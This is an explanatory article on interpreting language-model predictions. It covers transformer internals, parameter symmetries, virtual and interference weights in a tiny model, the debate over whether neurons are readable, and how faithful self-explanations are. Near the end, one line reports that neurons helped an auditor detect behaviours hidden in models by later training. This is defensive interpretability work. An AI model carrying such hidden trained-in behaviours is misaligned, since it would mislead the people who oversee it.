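# Explaining the predictions of large language models: what can be read from their weights and what their own explanations are worth

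## What the weights are and what it can mean to explain a prediction

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Surrounding software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this many times produces essays, code and conversations. The predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. Engineers design the procedure and the model's structure, but nobody chooses the individual numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer.

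Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a prediction from the network's internals. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a human can read. An easier approach is to ask the model. It will reply fluently to a "why" question, but the reply is produced by the same next-token prediction as the original answer and may not match the computation behind that answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Whether either approach succeeds depends on what counts as an explanation, which is easier to decide once the parts of the network have been described.

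### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Take the unfinished sentence "It was raining hard, so on the way out Maria took her". The software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a large table of weights, the embedding matrix, and the model looks up the row for each token in the sentence. A row is a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. As *Failure by Interference* (2025) sets out in its account of the architecture, this list, combined with information about the token's position, starts off the residual stream. (Some models bring in position later, inside the attention step.)

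The residual stream is a list of numbers at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the stream at any depth is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, using many heads that run in parallel. To update the stream at "her", a head multiplies the stream there by a query matrix to get a query, and multiplies the stream at "her" and at every earlier position by a key matrix to get a key for each. It scores each position by matching the query against that position's key, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It uses a value matrix to extract content from each position, blends that content according to the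 shares, passes the result through an output matrix, and adds it to the stream at "her". The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result, and adds that list back into the stream. The simplest nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many recent models use smoother or gated variants.

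After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix. The result is one output score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this last step as

p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L)),

where h_L is the stream after the last layer L, LN is a normalisation that keeps the numbers in a standard range, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3 for "umbrella", 2 for "coat" and 0 for "keys". The powers are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities come to 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. Adding 5 to all three scores would change nothing, since only the gaps between scores matter.

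### Weights, activations and the size of current models

The matrices just described hold the weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input: the contents of the residual stream, the attention shares, and the outputs of the neurons. Changing "raining" to "snowing" in the input leaves every weight as it was but changes the activations at that word and at the positions after it.

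Outsiders can study a model's weights only if its developer publishes them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights "released for anyone to download and run", in contrast to models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through their developers' servers. Published models are not far behind the proprietary frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind it on 3 December 2026.

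Parameter counts for open-weight models now span two orders of magnitude. The figures below come from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) for Kimi, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) for the Korean model A.X K2, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2026) for the rest.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use for one token |
|---|---|---|
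| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 3.8 billion |

The two columns differ because most of these models use a mixture of experts, which means that a layer has many MLP blocks side by side and only a few of them run for any one token. In such a layer, A.X K2 runs eight of 256 blocks for each token, plus one more that always runs. The model has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each. Its residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide and its vocabulary has 163,840 tokens, so its embedding matrix holds about 1.17 billion weights.

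### Why a single weight has no meaning alone

Sheer quantity is only part of the difficulty. A network with six weights is enough to show the rest of it. The inputs are a and b, there are two neurons, and the output is y:

h1 = ReLU(2a − b), h2 = ReLU(b), y = 3·h1 + h2

Now swap the two neurons. Multiply the incoming weights of the one that used to be second by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Do the opposite to the other, dividing what comes in by 10 and multiplying what goes out by 10:

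g1 = ReLU(10b), g2 = ReLU(0.2a − 0.1b), y = 0.1·g1 + 30·g2

At a = b = 1 the first network computes 3·1 + 1 = 4 and the second computes 0.1·10 + 30·0.1 = 4. At a = 2 and b = −1 both give 15. They agree on every other input too, because ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so the factor of 10 on the input side cancels the factor of a tenth on the output side. Yet almost none of the numbers in the second network match their counterparts in the first. Someone who concluded from the weight of 10 on b that b matters a great deal would have missed the 0.1 that cancels it.

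A layer of n neurons allows n! such orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) and, with ReLU, n freely chosen positive scalings. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. The widest MLP layers in A.X K2 have 18,432 neurons, and their number of orderings has more than 70,000 digits. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that, within a broad class of well-behaved rewritings of ReLU networks, only reordering and positive rescaling preserve the function whatever the weights are. Particular networks can allow other changes that preserve the function. For instance, a neuron that never switches on can have any outgoing weight.

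*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity that changes when the function stays the same is a property of the chosen parameters, not of what the network learned. In the small network, rescaling changes the individual weights but not their products along each path. The neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 3 gives the products 6 and −3. The rewritten version has incoming weights 0.2 and −0.1 and outgoing weight 30, which give the same products. The network has six weights and two free scalings, so its behaviour determines four numbers.

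Trained weights are still not entirely arbitrary. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the ratios between its incoming weights. So in a first layer, where a and b have fixed meanings, a neuron really does count a twice as much as b and in the opposite direction. In deeper layers even the ratios can shift, since the neurons feeding in may themselves have different scales. Training also influences the scale. Deng and colleagues point to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which tends to balance the overall size of a neuron's incoming weights against that of its outgoing weights.

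Attention weights can change in even more ways without affecting the model's output. Doubling every number in a head's query matrix and halving every number in its key matrix leaves the attention scores the same. So does any reversible change of coordinates for the queries, if the keys get the compensating change. The same is possible with the value and output matrices, and reordering the heads within a layer also leaves the output unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product of the value and output matrices affects what a head does, so neither matrix can be recovered separately from behaviour. Even the residual stream has no fixed axes, because rotating it leaves the model's output unchanged if every matrix that touches it is rotated to match.

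Some designs allow fewer rewritings of the weights. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that rotary position encoding, a common way of giving attention heads each token's position, rules out some of the query and key rewritings. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that in grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, all heads in a group must use the same change of coordinates.

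Li and Shen also give evidence that this matters in practice. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models number by number usually produces a poor model. Li and Shen first rewrote both models to align their coordinates, then blended them in varying proportions. With language models of 160 million parameters, the blends predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as the originals, and with models of more than a billion parameters, the blends were only slightly worse. Two lists of weights can therefore look unrelated and still be close once their coordinates are aligned.

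### Parts of a network

If single weights are too small a unit, neurons are an obvious next candidate, since a neuron's activation does not depend on its position in the layer. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a label for one is either a list of those things or a guess. For example, one neuron might have high activations on Korean text, on citations and on the word "left".

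One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. For example, a network could represent three concepts in two dimensions as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, measuring along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU clips the two negative readings to zero. The scheme works as long as concepts rarely occur together, because when the first two are both present, their readings drop to 0.5. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect superposition in transformers. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. Superposition remains a hypothesis, with evidence on both sides. Polysemantic neurons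 do not establish it, because two concepts in two dimensions would also produce them if their arrows were at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes.

The standard way to find out whether a part matters is ablation, which means removing or neutralising the part and seeing whether the output changes. In the small network at a = b = 1, setting h1 to zero changes the output from 4 to 1, and setting h2 to zero changes it from 4 to 3. Ablating the corresponding neurons in the rewritten network gives the same two results, so ablation measures something that the individual weights do not show. But each measurement applies to only one input. At a = 0 and b = 1, h1 is already zero, so removing it has no effect. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) zeroed 192 attention heads in Gemma 4 31B, one at a time, across four tasks, and estimated that the same work on models of 400 billion to a trillion parameters would take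 roughly ten times the resources.

### Four things "explaining a prediction" can mean

Suppose the model does put "umbrella" first in the sentence about Maria, and someone asks for an explanation. At least four different answers would be in order. (The findings about the model in this example are hypothetical.)

A **mechanistic explanation** describes the internal steps that caused the output. For example, a head in layer 12 might have carried information from "raining" to the position of "her", and a group of neurons in layer 20 might then have raised the score of "umbrella". A researcher can check this explanation by ablating the head and seeing whether the score falls.

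A **contrastive explanation** describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the sentence had begun "It was freezing", the model would have ranked "coat" first. Anyone who can run the model can check this, even without access to the weights. But there are always many such changes. Replacing "took" with "locked" would also have stopped the model from ranking "umbrella" first, and which change is worth reporting depends on what the person asking had in mind.

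A **statement of reasons** gives considerations that support the answer, such as that umbrellas keep off the rain and that people who go out in the rain tend to take one. A reader can assess it like any other argument, without looking at the model. This sense of explanation is the closest to justification in law and philosophy. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that human decision-makers treat self-explanations this way, as arguments to weigh rather than accounts of how the model computed the answer.

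A **general rule** predicts what the model will do in new cases. An example is "When a sentence mentions rain and someone leaving the house, the model predicts 'umbrella'." We can test such a rule by measuring how often it holds on sentences that weren't used to write it.

An explanation can easily be good in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a researcher changes "raining hard" to "sunny" and the model's top prediction is still "umbrella", because "took her umbrella" was a stock phrase in the training text. Rain is still a sensible reason to take an umbrella, but it doesn't explain what caused the prediction, since changing the weather made no difference. The rule about rain still predicts the model's output for every rainy sentence, but it doesn't show that the output is the same for sunny ones.

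A contrastive result also doesn't identify the mechanism. Two models could both switch their prediction to "coat" when the weather is "freezing", but one might use a head that reads the weather directly, while the other first copies the weather information to the position of the word "so", where a later head reads it. Even a complete mechanistic account of this one sentence may not provide a general rule, if the model uses other parts of the network for the next sentence.

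Three of the four kinds of explanation can be given exactly for the six-weight network. The mechanistic explanation is that when a = b = 1, h1 and h2 are both 1, so the output, 3h1 + h2, is 4. The contrastive explanation is that the output would have been 1 if a had been 0. The rule is that the output is 6a − 2b whenever b is not negative and 2a is at least b. The fourth kind, a statement of reasons, is not possible here because there is no question to which 4 would be a good answer.

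### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged their field to distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. If the weather made no difference to a model's prediction of "umbrella", the explanation "because it was raining" is plausible but unfaithful. A table of three hundred neurons with their effects on the score of "umbrella" might be faithful but convince nobody. Neither quality depends on whether the prediction was right, so a model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of how it got there. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps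 its users achieve their goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model.

Plausibility is the easier of Jacovi and Goldberg's two qualities to measure. Researchers ask people to rate the model's explanations, or compare them with human-written ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that ratings depend on the rater, since a lay reader may accept a medical explanation that a doctor would find flawed.

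Faithfulness cannot be checked directly, because nobody can read off the process that an explanation should match. Tests therefore rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identified three. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A lookup table of sums and a program that carries digits are a counterexample on the inputs they share, since they give the same answers by different processes. Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that it is unclear what counts as similar for language models, since removing a comma can change the output.

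The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Many tests rely on this assumption when they delete the words an explanation names and check whether the prediction changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted, though they grant that this can be a sign that the explanation was unfaithful. Contributions are not independent even in the six-weight network. When b is 1, raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 4, but when b is 3, the same change leaves the output at 3, so no single number for how much a matters is right in both cases.

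## A one-layer model with every connection written out

In the six-weight network, rescaling changed the individual weights but not their products along each path from input to output. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) apply the same idea to a real but very small language model. They multiply out the matrices on every path to get explicit numbers, called virtual weights, for the effect of each token, position and internal feature on each unit it feeds. Someone hoping to read a network like a program might start with this list, because a virtual weight describes the same link in every context where it appears.

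### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, it reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and its residual stream is 256 numbers wide. It has about 2.9 million weights, 2.1 million of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Turner and colleagues trained it on English text and code. They left out the normalisation steps found in larger transformers, which would have made the size of each link depend on the input.

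The simplest path skips both attention and the MLP. The embedding of the token "IN" is a list of 256 numbers, and the unembedding matrix has another list of 256 numbers for the output token "E". Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives one virtual weight, which is how much "IN" directly raises the score of "E". Rotating the axes of the residual stream would change both lists but not this sum.

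The MLP needs an extra step because its neurons may respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the MLP's output from the same input. The transcoder has 4,096 features, four for every neuron, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any given input. This is meant to make each feature respond to one recognisable thing. The imitation isn't perfect, so the researchers add the remaining error back, which gives the rewritten model the same outputs as the original.

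The rewritten model has six families of virtual weights. In the table, "Tokens" covers both the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions. Each of the three attention families has a separate set of weights for each head.

| Family | What a virtual weight gives | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to outputs | direct effect of the current token or position on an output score | 21.0 million |
| Tokens to features | direct effect of the current token or position on a feature | 21.0 million |
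| Features to outputs | effect of a feature on an output score | 16.8 million |
| Tokens to outputs through attention | effect on an output score of a token that a head attends to | 83.9 million |
| Tokens to features through attention | effect on a feature of a token that a head attends to | 83.9 million |
| Query-key pairs | how much one token or position draws a head's attention to another | 104.9 million |

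The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of weights that Turner and colleagues started with.

### Why the narrow stream creates unwanted links

Training cannot set the 331 million numbers independently. The 16.8 million direct links from input tokens to output tokens all come from the 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Training can make many of these links roughly right, but doing so also determines the values of the rest, whether or not they are right.

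A stream with only two dimensions shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the output token "E" has the list (1, 0), "T" has (0, 1), and "utions" has (0.7, 0.7), a direction that suits the other tokens it has to follow. Suppose also that "IN" must raise both "E" and "T" by 2 to fit the training text. The only embedding that does this is (2, 2), which also raises "utions" by 0.7 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.8. The largest link from "IN" is then to "utions", although nothing in the training text supports that link. Changing the direction of "utions" could remove the link, but would also disturb the links from every other token that relies on its present direction.

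With 256 dimensions there is far more room, but only 256 directions can be at right angles to one another, and the model has 4,096 output tokens. Turner and colleagues call a link between interpretable parts an interference weight if it passes through the narrow stream and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Interference weights are a form of superposition among connections, which is separate from whether individual neurons are tangled.

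### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text included academic titles in capitals, and the model learned to complete the name of the neurotransmitter ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN" it correctly predicts a final "E". Turner and colleagues split this prediction into the contributions of the direct path, attention and the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION", which would make the non-existent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" has the highest combined score because all three score it fairly high and their top tokens differ.

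The direct path combines the effects of the token and its position. For the token alone, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", as in the two-dimensional example, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This link makes the predictions slightly worse every time it affects them, though a person reading only the largest weights might conclude that the model had learned an obscure spelling pattern.

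That last claim is possible because the researchers can measure what each link does. They use two measures.

**Effectiveness** is how much a virtual weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. The formula is

effectiveness = ½ · average over the text of Var_p(a),

where a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the output scores at one position, and p is the list of probabilities the model gives to the tokens there. Var_p(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Adding the same amount to every score gives a variance of zero, which is right, because only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities. Half the variance approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predictions would move if the weight were gone. (The name "Fisher effectiveness" comes from the Fisher information matrix,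 which produces this variance.)

The role of probability in this formula explains most of the "utions" puzzle. A weight that adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 30 per cent has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.105, at that position. A weight twice as large on a token with a probability of 0.01 per cent has an effectiveness of only about 0.0002. Other paths make "utions" so improbable after "IN" that its large virtual weight is only around a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

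**Helpfulness** is the average change in the model's loss when the researchers ablate the weight. A weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. The loss at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, measured in nats. Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats per token, and the trained model's loss on held-out text is 3.38.

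A single weight usually helps in some places and hurts in others. In the earlier example, a weight adds 1 to the score of a token that has a probability of 30 per cent. Without the weight, the probability would be 13.6 per cent. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats where that token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 nats where another token does. At positions like this, the weight therefore helps on average only if the token comes next more than 21 per cent of the time. "utions" never comes next after "IN", so a positive weight between them can only do harm.

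Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight by averaging over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness also has an exact formula that takes little compute for weights that feed the output scores directly. For the other families it takes a lot of compute, so they measured it on samples, using a billion tokens.

### What the largest weights hide

Sorting the links from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and brings "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. All the top entries are now continuations in capitals. The largest virtual weights are sometimes helpful, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they point to a full stop used in East Asian writing and to the fragments that begin Chinese characters, and re-sorting barely changes the list. For a feature that responds to the ends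 of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights point to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those links down too, but some harmful links remain among the helpful ones.

Another feature fires on line breaks in blocks of computer code. It is driven by attention to earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public" and closing brackets. Spaces attract about as much of this input as line breaks do, but their strongly negative weights on the direct path stop them from setting the feature off. The line-break token itself has only a weak positive weight on that path. The largest positive inputs there are positions in the text, which would suggest that the feature counts tokens, but Turner and colleagues found that position information arriving through attention has the opposite sign and nearly cancels them.

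In this case the virtual weights contained the correct explanation, but finding it required measuring each link's effect and checking how inputs cancel each other out. Someone could test this mechanistic explanation by ablating the negative weights on spaces, which should make the feature start to fire on spaces.

### How many links the model needs

If most of the 331 million virtual weights were interference, deleting them would leave a much smaller model that people could read. Turner and colleagues deleted the weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to a fall of about 1 per cent in the typical probability of the correct next token. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 nats, a fall of about 7 per cent. Deleting the same number of weights in order of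 size, smallest first, raised the loss far more.

So a large majority of the links are close to dispensable. But the remaining 15 per cent still number about 50 million, in a model that began with 2.9 million. When the researchers kept only 1 per cent, roughly the original number, the predictions became much worse.

Helpfulness gives another estimate of how many virtual weights matter. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6 per cent had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7 per cent had no effect at all. Many of the helpful weights may matter very little, and some of the averages are too close to zero to distinguish from chance, but tens of per cent remain helpful without those. The harmful weights are nearly as numerous but much weaker. Over the whole sample, the total benefit from helpful weights is about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones.

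The benefit is concentrated in a few weights. Keeping 90 per cent of the total, which Turner and colleagues call the helpfulness mass, requires 2.43 per cent of the virtual weights, and keeping 99 per cent requires 13.6 per cent. Scaled up to the whole model, these are about 8 million and 45 million links. The smaller figure is based on only 189 weights in the sample. It also assumes that the effect of removing many weights at once equals the sum of their individual effects, which the researchers expect is not quite true.

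Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when its units are tokens, positions and transcoder features, meaning that it has too many useful links to read. They doubt that a better way of scoring links would help much, since deleting by effectiveness already gets down to about the share of links the model needs, judging by helpfulness. They blame the choice of units. Suppose that 1,000 tokens can end a French word and 1,000 can begin the next one. The rule that French follows French takes a million links if each ending is linked directly to each beginning, but only 2,000 if they all connect through a single unit for "French". The transcoder could also be improved, since several of its features still respond to unrelated things. Other researchers look for better units by splitting the weight matrices into learned parts, or train models with few nonzero weights from the start.

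### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Turner and colleagues used a transcoder because they thought the model's own neurons were tangled. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread the evidence for this. Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce that evidence while at OpenAI. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network.

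The most famous tangled neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Another standard example was a circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

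Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers. In the new version, Cammarata judges 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have done so more. This is good evidence that a poor architecture can produce neurons that mix unrelated concepts even when the network has enough neurons to separate them. However, the evidence comes from one family of image models, and it relies on Cammarata's own judgement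 of which neurons are easy to interpret.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixed neurons arise through recursive generalisation, in which each new case a neuron picks up is close to an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The explanation is most convincing where snapshots from training show the intermediate steps, because an imaginative person can connect almost any two topics.

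Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Neurons in many current models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign counts as a separate pole. A neuron that is positive for one topic and negative for an unrelated one would therefore count as two poles with one main job each. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

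### How far the measurements have moved since 2023

Earlier results were very different. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI popularised automated neuron labelling with *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 passages of text along with the activations of one neuron in the much older GPT-2 XL, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on text from the description alone, and the description was scored by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

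The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable because the models are different, the labelling tools have improved, and the criterion has changed from predicting a neuron's activations to judging whether its strong activations have a common theme. A neuron with erratic weak activations could easily pass the newer test and fail the older one.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion paper to the essay, reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, first zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the expert blocks on each pass through the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports the decision to concentrate on strong activations. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into what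 they call modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested the descriptions by extending the 2023 approach. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The second test is much harder to pass than the first. A description such as "legal documents" will distinguish a contract from random text even if the neuron responds only to a few phrases in it. A description that lists two unrelated topics can do well in both tests. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the neurons are predictable than that each has a single meaning,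 and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

A neuron's contribution to the stream can be simpler than the range of text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron raises the score of "John", a name that an automated description of its activations did not mention. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

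### Small circuits built from neurons

Even a clearly labeled neuron is little help in explaining a prediction if the prediction depends on hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at how many neurons are needed to explain a prediction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which can continue with "are" but not "is", and compared them with versions in which the subject was switched between singular and plural. Their score was the difference between the model's logits for the two verb forms.

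Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this gap and kept the highest-ranked as a circuit. They then fixed every other neuron at its average activation and measured the fraction of the gap that survived. They call this fraction faithfulness, and a perfect circuit scores 1. (It measures how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, which is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation.) They also did the reverse, fixing the neurons inside the circuit and leaving the rest alone. If the gap disappears, the circuit left out nothing important and gets the ideal score of 0 on their measure of completeness.

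About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both. Circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break activations down into many rarely active features, were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured such features partly because researchers tested the output of the MLP after its final matrix, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a fixed set of axes that the stream lacks. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

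In another experiment, the researchers found small groups of neurons for the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They could change the model's answer by adjusting these neurons, which is stronger evidence for an internal step than a label alone.

However, the figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons, while attention works as usual, and the test measures only the gap between two verb forms in sentences built from templates. Preserving everything the model predicts takes many more neurons, as one of the replies to Cammarata's essay shows.

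### Replies to the essay

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss from the Goodfire experiment and applied it as a limit to 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep on every token. Within a family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rises in the three other families of dense models (those without experts) in the study, though in IBM's Granite models only by a factor of 1.4.

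The model that Goodfire tested has a shared expert, a block of neurons that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai finds that when those neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's procedure, compared with the 7.8 per cent reported for the chosen experts. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens sent to it. In two such models, sorting tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the models' own routing did. No one has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, which sends tokens to experts differently.

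None of this refutes the 90 per cent figure, because a model might use 286,000 neurons on each token and each might have a clear function. The number of neurons affects how long an explanation would be; inneratom-ai plans to test the labels in a separate study.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports objections from three other critics to the essay's broader conclusions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Hilton's number and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because researchers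 can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Readable neurons have some practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons selected by their labels and outputs generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in models by later training.

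### Whether readable neurons make readable weights

The two sides are partly describing different parts of the network. Cammarata's evidence is about neurons, while Turner and colleagues found interference in the links that pass through the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both can be right. On this view, a well-trained model that is short of capacity compresses its concepts in the residual stream, where the need for space is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons, because compressing everywhere would create too much noise.

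Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, took patterns of interference common to two small models and used them to shift the behaviour of much larger models from other families, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Arbitrary packing of concepts should differ between networks, so this result suggests that superposition is less random than it seemed. It fits with Cammarata's view that the groupings have reasons behind them, even though the patterns looked counterintuitive. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges an assumption common to most accounts of superposition, that each concept has its own direction in the stream. Hewitt trained a single list of numbers that, added to a model's activations at four different strengths, steered it towards four different tasks. If strength can change what a direction means, multiplying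 a virtual weight by a larger activation may change its effect instead of only strengthening it.

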